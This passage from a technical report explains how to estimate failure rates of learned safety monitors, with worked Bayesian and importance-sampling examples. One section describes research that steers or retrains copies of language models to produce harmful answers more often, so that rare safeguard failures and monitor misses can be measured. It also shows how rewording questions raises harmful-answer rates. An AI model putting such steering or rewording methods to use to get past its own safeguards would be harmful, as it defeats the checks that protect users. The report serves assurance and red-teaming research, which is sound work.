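Ashmore argues that developers should estimate failure probabilities wherever they can, because leaving software out of the calculation can misdirect safety work. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if component C fails, or if components A and B both fail. A is software, B is a mechanical backup with a failure rate of 10⁻², and C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. If engineers assume that the software practically never fails, C causes almost all the risk, so they spend their money improving C. But if the software's failure rate is really 10⁻², A and B together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C. Making C perfect would then remove only about 9% of the risk.

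An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid that mistake. This is much easier than proving a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and it suits learned monitors because their miss rates are often high enough to measure with a few thousand demands.

For some monitors, Ashmore suggests testing every input that calls for action, which is practical if there are only a few million of them. Testing them all leaves no statistical uncertainty about missed detections, but testers have to examine false alarms separately. This could work for a monitor that reads a few coarse sensor values, but not for one that reads images, since even ten greyscale pixels with 256 levels each have about 10²⁴ possible combinations.

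Ashmore doubts that standards will ever require failure probabilities for software, because a standard has to cover all software, including software for which nobody can produce a credible figure. Developers who do only what a standard requires may therefore skip a four-hour test.

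## Can a rare failure rate be shown with fewer tests?

The computing takes only four hours, but testing a learned monitor also requires labelled examples, and supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 of them without a miss. Assessors can reduce that number by counting evidence they had before testing began, such as the record of similar monitors. They can also test mainly on inputs where failures are likely, then correct the result for that selection.

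### Starting from a stated belief

When tests produce few or no failures, a Bayesian assessor's conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief, or prior. But nobody can justify a complete prior, a curve that gives the probability of every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions they have no evidence for.

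In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the PFD is at most 1 in 100,000", instead of a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim, and the assessor reports that confidence.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They had met an informal version of it in the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor, where the reasoning seemed to be that experts who were fairly confident in a PFD of 10⁻⁴ could claim 10⁻³ and treat that figure as certain.

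An expert's belief that a system is reliable supports very little without testing, because in the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. To safely use 10⁻³ as the chance of failure on the next demand, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 10⁻⁴. Even a short test helps a lot, because a system that always fails cannot pass it. For example, if an expert is 99% confident that the PFD is below 0.0005, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands.

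For a claim about the PFD itself, let ε be the target in the assessor's stated belief, θ the prior confidence that the monitor meets it, and p the bound to be claimed, which must be higher than ε. After n failure-free trials, the lowest confidence that fits the belief is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest PFD that still meets the target. It puts the remaining probability just above p, where a monitor breaks the claim by the smallest margin and is hardest for tests to expose. Setting the confidence to c and solving for n gives

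n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the PFD is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The top of the fraction is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and the bottom is about 0.00009. The assessor therefore needs about 8,300 failure-free trials, compared with 30,000 without the prior.

In CBI, 95% confidence means that the assessor assigns the claim a probability of at least 95%. Zhao and colleagues point out that this differs from confidence in the classical sense.

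The saving depends almost entirely on the prior confidence.

| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, so the claim depends entirely on prior belief. Below about 56% prior confidence, CBI requires more tests than the classical rule. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the classical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers requires 275 million fatality-free miles. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than humans, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10%.

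The stated target also limits the claims that testing can support. If the assessor has expressed no belief about PFDs below 1 in 100,000, no number of successful trials will support a claim below that figure. A target close to the claim does not reduce the number of trials needed. With 90% confidence in a target of 9 in 100,000, the same claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 75,000 trials.

### What could justify 90% for a trained model?

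Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended after long use. An assessor would then reduce that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated operation without failures could raise it again.

Few learned monitors have such a history. The rule in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a 90% chance that a ninth project succeeds after eight successes in eight projects. But showing with 95% confidence that each of the eight monitors had a PFD below 1 in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 failure-free demands on each, or 2.4 million in total. Most of the published miss rates mentioned so far for learned detectors and monitors are several per cent, which is evidence against such a strong belief.

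Zhao and colleagues also expect confidence in self-driving cars to come partly from simple backup systems that use no machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. This argument does not apply when the safety subsystem is itself the trained model. Zhao and colleagues call finding support for strong enough prior beliefs about self-driving cars "an unsolved problem".

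A good record for the previous version of a monitor is weaker evidence for the new version than it seems. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles before its developers update it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the assessor had strong direct belief in the old version's safety but believes only that the new one is no worse. The same reasoning applies when developers retrain a monitor.

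Assessors can also ask experts for their judgement. Salako and Muhammad note that formal elicitation methods, which American nuclear regulators have used for risk assessments, make expert judgements more transparent and less prone to bias. But these methods cannot supply knowledge the experts lack, and Bishop and colleagues observe that experts are very poor at judging extremely small probabilities.

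The prior is easier to justify for modest claims. With 90% prior confidence in a PFD of 1 in 1,000, supporting a claim of 1 in 100 takes 83 failure-free trials instead of 300. Eight earlier monitors with 3,000 failure-free demands each would support that prior, and a developer with several products could plausibly have those records. CBI is therefore most believable for learned monitors in the range where ordinary testing is already practical.

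### What one failure does

Learned monitors usually make some errors in testing, and under CBI a single error greatly increases the number of trials needed. Suppose the assessor in the worked example also assumes that no monitor can have a failure probability below 2 in a billion. After one failure, the worst prior has its 90% probability at that floor instead of at 1 in 100,000, because such a good monitor would almost never have failed. Regaining 95% confidence then takes about 116,000 trials in total, 14 times as many as with no failures. The classical rule, which ignores prior belief, needs about 47,000.

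Salako and Muhammad extended this analysis in August 2026 to the car monitor described earlier. Their claim covers false alarms and missed detections together. The result depends on whether the log records the type of each failure, and on whether the assessor can set a floor for each type or only for both combined. They proved a theorem for each of the four combinations.

| What the log records | Floor on the total only | Separate floors for false alarms and misses |
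|---|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | Confidence recovers | Confidence recovers |
| The type of each failure | Confidence never recovers | Confidence recovers, sometimes far more slowly |

With no failures, all four theorems require the same number of trials. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type but has a floor only on the total failure rate can have no confidence in the claim. This assessor has not ruled out that good monitors make only one type of error. If the failure was a false alarm, then in the worst case no monitor that satisfies the claim ever raises a false alarm. The probability that this monitor satisfies the claim is therefore zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

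Separate floors prevent this by ruling out monitors that never make one of the errors. Regaining confidence after a failure can still take very long. In Salako and Muhammad's main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the error probability is at most about 1 in 10 billion. If a failure follows roughly 900 billion correct decisions, regaining 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of failure would calculate that about a thousandth as many are needed.

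The gap is so large because, after 900 billion correct decisions, the claimed bound is less than 1% above the target. For the more ordinary claim of 1 in 10,000, with a floor of 1 in a billion for each type of error, knowing the type raises the total only from about 116,000 to 136,000 trials. The case in which confidence never recovers does not depend on the numbers in this way.

A coarse log can therefore make a careful assessor overconfident. The assessor chooses the worst prior for the information in the log, but the result is guaranteed to be cautious only for that information. For logs that are already incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every way of dividing the failures into types and reporting the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

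Oddly, an assessor who wants confidence to recover has to argue that there is a limit to how well the monitor can avoid each kind of error. This is easy to argue for most learned monitors. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. An assessor who cares only about missed detections could also exclude false alarms and apply the simpler formula to true demands, but this again requires a log that distinguishes true demands from false alarms.

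### Beliefs hidden in a convenient prior

In their earlier paper *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) instead asked how likely a program is to handle the next m demands without failure. Operators often want to know this, for instance about the demands expected during a monitor's working life.

They compared CBI with a uniform prior, which treats every possible PFD as equally likely. For CBI, they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to a PFD below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. CBI then used the worst-case distribution of probability within each range. The table shows how many demands, including the failures, a program must face before the chance of handling the next 46 without failure reaches 99%.

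| Failures seen | Demands needed with the uniform prior | Demands needed with CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The probabilities of the three ranges are the same in both columns. The tenfold difference in the first row comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads belief within each range. An assessor rarely has evidence for that spread, which is an optimistic assumption here even though a uniform prior looks neutral.

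In this analysis, if the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges, a single failure also makes the worst-case chance of future success zero, however many successes surround it. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the program is probably very reliable but not perfect. Salako and Muhammad defend the zero as a correct report of how little the assessor has ruled out. That is fair, but an operator who has seen one failure in a million demands would learn nothing useful from a result of zero.

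The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the PFD differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another will err on the optimistic side, so each new claim needs its own calculation.

### When a perfect record lowers confidence

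All these formulas assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao allow an assessor to doubt this. Their model includes both the overall chance of failure and the chance of failure given that the previous trial failed. If the second is larger than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes.

Even a small probability of clustering can reverse the effect of testing. If the assessor in the worked example puts that probability at 1%, the model gives these worst-case levels of confidence that the PFD is below 1 in 10,000.

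| Trials, all without failure | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95% | 94% |
| 44,000 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 155,000 | Over 99.99% | 95% |
| 450,000 | Over 99.99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.4% |

Confidence peaks after about 44,000 trials and then falls, even though the monitor has never failed. The worst prior assigns the 1% probability to a monitor that violates the claim but passes every later trial once it has passed the first. A monitor with a PFD of 1 in 100,000 would probably fail at least once in a million trials, so a perfect record of that length is evidence for the monitor that violates the claim.

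Faulty testing equipment can produce an endless run of successes. Salako and Zhao mention a test generator that never produces the difficult inputs and an oracle that fails to report failures. In one of their examples, a program has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can claim with 99% confidence that the program's failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about clustering, the bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

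They found an exception for programs that might have no faults, such as a simple reactor protection system. A perfect program can pass any number of tests. Nobody can plausibly expect perfection from an image classifier, so this exception helps little with learned monitors.

Developers can also reduce the doubt about the tests. If a monitor judges each input separately, testers can draw every test from a different, randomly chosen occasion, which removes clustering caused by the weather or the road. They can check the test equipment by including inputs that they know the monitor misses and confirming that the equipment reports those failures. Salako and Zhao show that a few isolated, genuine failures can let confidence approach certainty in the long run, because they rule out the explanation that the tests could never fail.

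### Making failures commoner

Importance sampling saves tests without any prior belief about the failure rate. Testers draw inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, and give each result a weight that corrects for how much they favoured that input. With the operational profile P(x) and the failure marker F(x) from the PFD formula, and Q(x) for the probability of input x in the test, the estimate from n test inputs is

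PFD ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 demands on a car's monitor comes in fog, and the monitor misses a tenth of those but no others. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 1 in 10,000, so testers who sampled 10,000 demands at random from real service would expect one miss.

Now they draw 1,000 demands, half of them in fog, and can expect about 50 misses. Fog is 500 times as common in the test as in service, so each miss gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is 0.0001, the correct PFD. Its standard error is about 14%. Ordinary testing would need about 526,000 demands to be as precise.

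The method works this well only if the testers know where the failures are. Suppose the monitor also misses 1 in 10,000 demands in clear weather, for an unforeseen reason. The true PFD is then about 2 in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that the 500 clear-weather tests contain none of these misses, in which case the testers would report half the true figure with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the other 5% of cases, one clear-weather miss with a weight of about 2 would multiply the estimate by about 20. A high estimate from importance sampling is better evidence than a low one, because failures that the test distribution neglects don't appear in most samples.

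### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to language models, using 313 harmful questions and five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each question, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

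Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built a less safe copy of each model. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates refusing from complying, and shifted the activations along it to make harmful answers more common. They sampled answers from this steered copy and weighted each by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. This method suits language models because their developers can calculate the exact probability of any text.

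If the copy differs too much from the original, a few very large weights dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the two models' word probabilities, or had the copy write only the opening words and the original model write the rest. They used a tenth of the questions to choose the settings. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

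*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reaches rarer events than steering activations does. The method retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event, using a smooth training signal that rewards getting closer to it. When the weights become unstable, the training holds the copy closer to the original. Unlike steering, the method needs no examples of the event to start from, which helps because examples of a one-in-a-billion event are hard to get.

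Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 1 in a billion, all of which could also be estimated another way. For the most easily verified events, those with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method averaged over 800 times the efficiency of ordinary sampling, even with training included.

These estimates are impressive but still rough by the standards of a safety claim. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error across runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. An estimate of 1 in 10 million could correspond to a true probability as high as 1 in 600,000, and each SIL band is only a factor of ten wide. Both models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking hundreds of events takes so much sampling.

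Both methods estimate the risk for one fixed input, and small changes to that input can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. 10,000 ordinary samples are far too few to check the lower figure, but the researchers did confirm that the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

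They then tried to forecast the risk posed by questions they had not yet tested. If a fraction g of all questions has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds it is 1 − gⁿ. If g is 99.9% and n is 1,000, this chance is 63%. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. This was a favourable test because the researchers split a single set at random, whereas users might ask quite different questions.

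### The judge's errors

Angell and colleagues used language models trained or instructed to act as judges to decide which outputs were failures, and they acknowledge that these judges make mistakes. Importance sampling gives an accurate estimate of how often the judge would label an output a failure, which is the true failure rate only if the judge's labels are correct.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, and the judge flags all of these but also 1 in 10,000 harmless answers. The estimated failure rate will settle at about 11 in 100,000, which is eleven times too high. More samples will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error. People can correct it by reading the flagged answers, since there are few of them.

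Harmful answers that the judge accepts are a worse problem. If the judge misses half of them, the estimate is half the true rate, and the missed answers are scattered among thousands that nobody reads. Yang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing events they could verify, so their accuracy figures do not show how well the method would measure something as vague as harm.

A judge used to test a monitor does almost the same job as the monitor. To measure how often a screening classifier misses harmful requests, the judge has to recognise the ones the classifier misses. If both fail to recognise the same harmful request, the test counts the miss as a correct decision. A judge can be slower and more expensive than a monitor that must answer at once, and people can review its difficult cases. Even so, a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests requires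 a judge that overlooks fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the requests the monitor allows, or a correction for those it overlooks.

### From rare outputs to missed detections

The methods carry over most easily to a monitor that reads a language model's answers. For a fixed question, the rare event is "the answer is harmful and the monitor allows it". If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and 1 in a million is harmful and allowed, the monitor misses 1% of the harmful answers to that question. The unsafe copy would need different training, though, because it has to produce the harmful answers that the monitor allows, in proportions close enough to the original's to keep the weights stable. If it wrote only blatantly harmful answers, the monitor would catch them and the estimated miss rate would be close to zero.

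For a frozen monitor that reads requests or camera images, the randomness comes from the inputs, so sampling its output repeatedly on the same input adds no information. Testers would have to search over inputs instead. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work by Wu and Hilton that does this for language models, estimating how often random inputs make a particular word the model's most likely next word. Estimating how often a monitor returns the verdict "allow" is a similar task, but an "allow" is a missed detection only if the input was dangerous.

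Such a search needs the probability of each input to calculate the weights. For text, Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users, which could assign a probability to each request. Camera images have no comparable model, but testers could use a simulator. They could sample the conditions that produce an image, such as fog, the sun's position and a pedestrian's clothing, from a distribution based on road data. Any error in that distribution would directly affect the estimated failure rate.

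## Do test results hold in service?

Even an accurate model of today's roads goes out of date. A PFD holds only for one operational profile, so the failure rate can change when the profile does, even if the monitor stays the same.

Suppose a car's monitor misses 0.1% of demands by day and 2% at night. Its PFD then depends on what share of its demands come at night.

| Share of demands at night | PFD | Band, for low demand |
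|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00195 | SIL 2 |
| 20% | 0.0048 | SIL 2 |
| 50% | 0.0105 | SIL 1 |
| 100% | 0.02 | SIL 1 |

If the developers tested the monitor on a commuter's mix of demands, with 5% of them at night, a taxi firm that does half its work at night would see more than five times the failure rate they measured.

An assessor who knows both miss rates can calculate how much the mix of day and night demands can change before a claimed PFD no longer holds. A claim that the PFD is below 0.005 holds until about 21% of demands come at night. No mix of day and night can raise the PFD above 0.02, so an assessor who cannot predict the mix can still claim that figure. But both claims hold only if the two miss rates stay fixed. If all the night-time tests took place on dry, lit streets, nobody knows the miss rate on a wet country road.

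Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a monitor receives in service and those used in training or testing. Familiar conditions may occur in new proportions, which an assessor can correct for by reweighting the test results. The monitor may also encounter conditions that nobody tested.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Day and night are very coarse categories. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into thousands of small cells and apply the same sum:

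failure probability = Σ (share of inputs in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method, which estimates the chance that a classifier mislabels its next input. For a safety monitor, an assessor would apply it to demands and count only missed detections.

The method has four steps:

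1. Testers measure how close together examples with different correct labels can be, and make the cells smaller than that. Every input in a cell should then have the same correct label.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded example over its surroundings to give a smooth distribution.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count the classifier's errors.
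4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in both.

The main advantage is that one labelled example supplies the correct answer for any number of test inputs in its cell.

The first trial used a challenge that Siemens Mobility had set, in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two classes. The researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells. Errors clustered along the border between the classes, where inputs were also most common, so weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the average error rate from 0.30% to 0.49%. They then applied the method to two more sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

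| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Cell-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

The estimate is lower than the ordinary test error for all three sets of points, and almost ten times lower for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output. But if the test sets follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree.

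The rule for empty cells may explain the gap. If a cell contains no labelled example, the testers treat the classifier's own most frequent answer there as correct. A classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore scores perfectly there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is widest for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues say the rule is "a strong assumption" if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, which are the regions a safety assessor most needs to find.

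The published upper bounds also look too low. For the Siemens points, the 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the method's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of about 0.9%.

### Why images are harder

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would give about 10²³⁶ cells, far too many to test.

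Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network that compresses each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided this smaller space into cells, estimated how often images fall into each one and tested only the most common cells. For each, they generated small random variations of its images and counted the errors. At the reported speeds, the 170,000 MNIST cells would take about 20 hours and the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells about 43 hours.

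The method treats every small change to the pixels as equally likely, but rain, dusk and a dirty lens change pixels in patterns. The 23.44% for CIFAR-10 is therefore an error rate for randomly distorted images, and the rate in service could be very different. Zhao and colleagues list realistic variation within a cell among the problems they have not solved.

They suggest handling the untested cells cautiously, by testing enough common cells to cover 99% of expected inputs and counting the rest as failures. With 1% of inputs counted as failures, nobody could claim a PFD below 0.01, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 would require tested cells that cover more than 99.99% of demands.

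Dong and colleagues instead tested a random sample of small regions around recorded images. They applied this version to a simulated underwater robot that recognises six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For each robot, they compared ordinary training with training on deliberately distorted images, which makes a model more robust. Training on distorted images lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate. On the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81. By their estimates, such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness, so robustness tests alone are a poor guide to failures in service.

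### Rates for named situations

Cells can also be conditions that people recognise, such as a rainy night. CUBICS, a method Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, counts hits and misses separately for each combination of weather and time of day. Their road-traffic detector found 65% of 4,242 people on clear days and 58% of 375 on rainy nights. It found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%.

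CUBICS multiplies each situation's rate by how often the situation occurs. If those frequencies come from the same data as the rates, the overall result is 65%, the same as simple pooling gives, but its measure of uncertainty is about 21 times larger. The separate rates become useful when the mix of situations changes. If a fifth of all encounters were in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector would find about 57% of people, or between 54% and 61% given the uncertainty in the rate for fog.

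The car can't always identify its situation with certainty. If it gives rain a probability of 80%, CUBICS adds 0.8 of each hit or miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Misidentified situations can badly distort detection rates where data are scarce. If 1% of the clear-day records were mislabelled as "fog at dawn or dusk", the detection rate for fog would rise from 23% to about 50%. Herd and colleagues conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and don't create false confidence. But by their formula, the 42 mislabelled records would also cut the uncertainty for fog from 0.083 to 0.03, so the detection rate would look both higher and more certain.

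The number of situations also grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, most of them without data. CUBICS starts each combination at a 50% chance of failure, and the alternative is to assume that the monitor works in situations nobody has tested. The 50% starting value hardly matters for a detector that misses a third of people, but it would dominate the estimate behind a strict claim. If untested situations made up 1% of a monitor's demands, they would add 0.005 to its estimated PFD, five times the limit for a claim of 1 in 1,000.

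### A warning or a corrected rate?

Some systems check for distribution shift while they run. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a leader. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training images for the sign the network reports. SafeML compares the distributions of red, green and blue pixel values and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large. If that probability is 1% or less for any colour, it flags the image as unreliable.

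A Bayesian network, which links variables through conditional probabilities, then combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It calculates the probability of each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When speed and distance are normal, a flag raises the probability of critical failure from 4% to 54%, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

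The 54% is not a corrected failure rate. It drops to 42% if the vehicle is speeding, although speeding does not make the network more likely to have read the sign correctly. Calculating a corrected rate would require knowing what share of flagged signs the network misreads. The experiments cannot provide that share because Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on signs they already knew the network had misread.

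They also report some false alarms and misses, but no overall rate for either. False alarms could be common, because a single image usually has a narrower range of pixel values than a large set of training images. The misread image in their main example stood out partly because of this narrower range.

Dario and colleagues point out that models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, so even a perfect shift detector would raise some false alarms and miss some errors. They therefore combined three monitors for a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, the second compares properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third looks for signs of error inside the model. When the researchers added fog, blur and noise to the test images, the first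 monitor could not detect the changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

For images that the model got wrong, they measured the share that each monitor rejected and the share that it let through. They also measured the share of good images that it rejected. These scores are more useful to an assessor than a count of unfamiliar images, but they also depend on the mix of disturbances in the test.

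After detecting a shift, the system can correct its failure rate only if familiar conditions have changed in frequency and each condition's miss rate is known. It can then count how often each condition occurs and recalculate the weighted sum of the miss rates. Zhao and colleagues note that this count needs no labels, so it takes much less work than measuring error rates. For a safety monitor, however, each condition should be weighted by its share of demands, the dangerous moments the monitor is meant to catch. Unlabelled recordings can be used to measure how much driving takes place in fog, but not what share of the dangerous moments occur there.

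If the conditions are new, the detector can only give a warning. The vehicle can then slow down or hand over to a fallback system, but nobody can calculate the monitor's failure rate in those conditions until someone has collected and labelled examples from them.

### Judging the interventions

After an intervention, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad propose logging the software version, driving conditions and all inputs for each decision so that analysts have the data to do this.

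Salako and Muhammad describe an American field trial of connected-vehicle warnings in which the cars recorded sensor data ten times a second, along with video. Analysts used these records to separate valid alerts from false ones and to identify missed alerts. Another team reconstructed how self-driving cars would have moved on public roads, including how other drivers might have responded. In a simulator, researchers can record a run without the monitor and replay it with the monitor on to see both outcomes.

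These judgements affect the PFD as well as the false alarm rate, because every necessary intervention counts as a demand. If the log of 50,000 decisions discussed earlier contains 200 interventions and 2 missed detections, and analysts find 198 of the interventions necessary, there were 200 demands and the PFD is 2 in 200, or 0.01. If a different simulation finds only 98 necessary, there were 100 demands and the PFD is 0.02. The dangerous failure rate per hour is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the 2 misses and the length of the log.

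Developers can avoid some reconstruction by running the monitor in shadow mode, in which it records its verdicts but cannot act on them. But if a human driver or another safety system brakes first, analysts still have to work out what would have happened without the braking.

### Evidence after retraining

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, warn that changing a system or its use creates problems for arguments based on accident-free operation. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between major changes, and count a new decision threshold as a major change.

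Some updates are easy to assess, such as lowering the danger score above which a monitor intervenes. On the same inputs, the new version will intervene every time the old one did, so it cannot miss more demands. The old evidence about missed detections therefore still applies in full, but the evidence about false alarms does not. Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it can fix fifty misses and introduce ten new ones.

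Developers can look for new misses by running both versions on recorded inputs. On the same inputs,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new misses

where a new miss is a demand that the old version caught and the new one does not. Showing with 95% confidence that new misses occur less than λ times an hour takes 3/λ hours of recordings without one. This is as long as a fresh test of the new version would take, but it needs far less labelling, since people only have to examine the cases where the old version intervened and the new one did not.

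Pooling new results with old ones can hide a decline in a monitor's performance. CUBICS gives all past observations equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this can make its estimates overconfident. Suppose a monitor missed 100 of 100,000 demands before an update and 10 of 1,000 afterwards. The combined miss rate is 0.11%, but the current version's rate is about 1%.

Zhao and colleagues use a conservative Bayesian method to count a car's miles from before an update as evidence about the updated car. The method also works for an unchanged car in a new environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to a car that drives in the same city in different seasons. If the assessor believes that the chance of failure per scenario is no greater in the new season, the earlier evidence reduces the new evidence required. That belief is easier to defend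 for a change from winter to summer than from summer to winter.

Whether a retrained monitor is "no worse" can depend on who uses it. Suppose retraining halves the daytime miss rate in the opening example from 0.1% to 0.05% but raises the night-time rate from 2% to 2.5%. The PFD falls from 0.00195 to about 0.0017 for the commuter but rises from 0.0105 to about 0.0128 for the taxi firm. Developers who tested only the commuter's mix of day and night driving would release an update that makes the taxis less safe.

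## Do the monitor and the system it guards fail independently?

A monitor's failure rate can change when developers update the system it guards, even if they don't retrain the monitor. The monitor's demands come largely from that system, so changing the system also changes the monitor's operational profile.

Engineers often estimate the accident rate by multiplying the system's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate. If a car's driving software creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one demand in 1,000, the product is one accident in a million hours. By the failure-free rule, showing that accident rate directly with 95% confidence takes 3 million hours of driving. Showing the two factors separately takes only 3,000 hours of driving and 3,000 simulated demands, although the combined confidence is then only 90%.

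Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous situations that this software creates. If the software fails mainly in scenes where the monitor also fails, the car could have an accident every 1,000 hours, as if it had no monitor.

### What independence is worth

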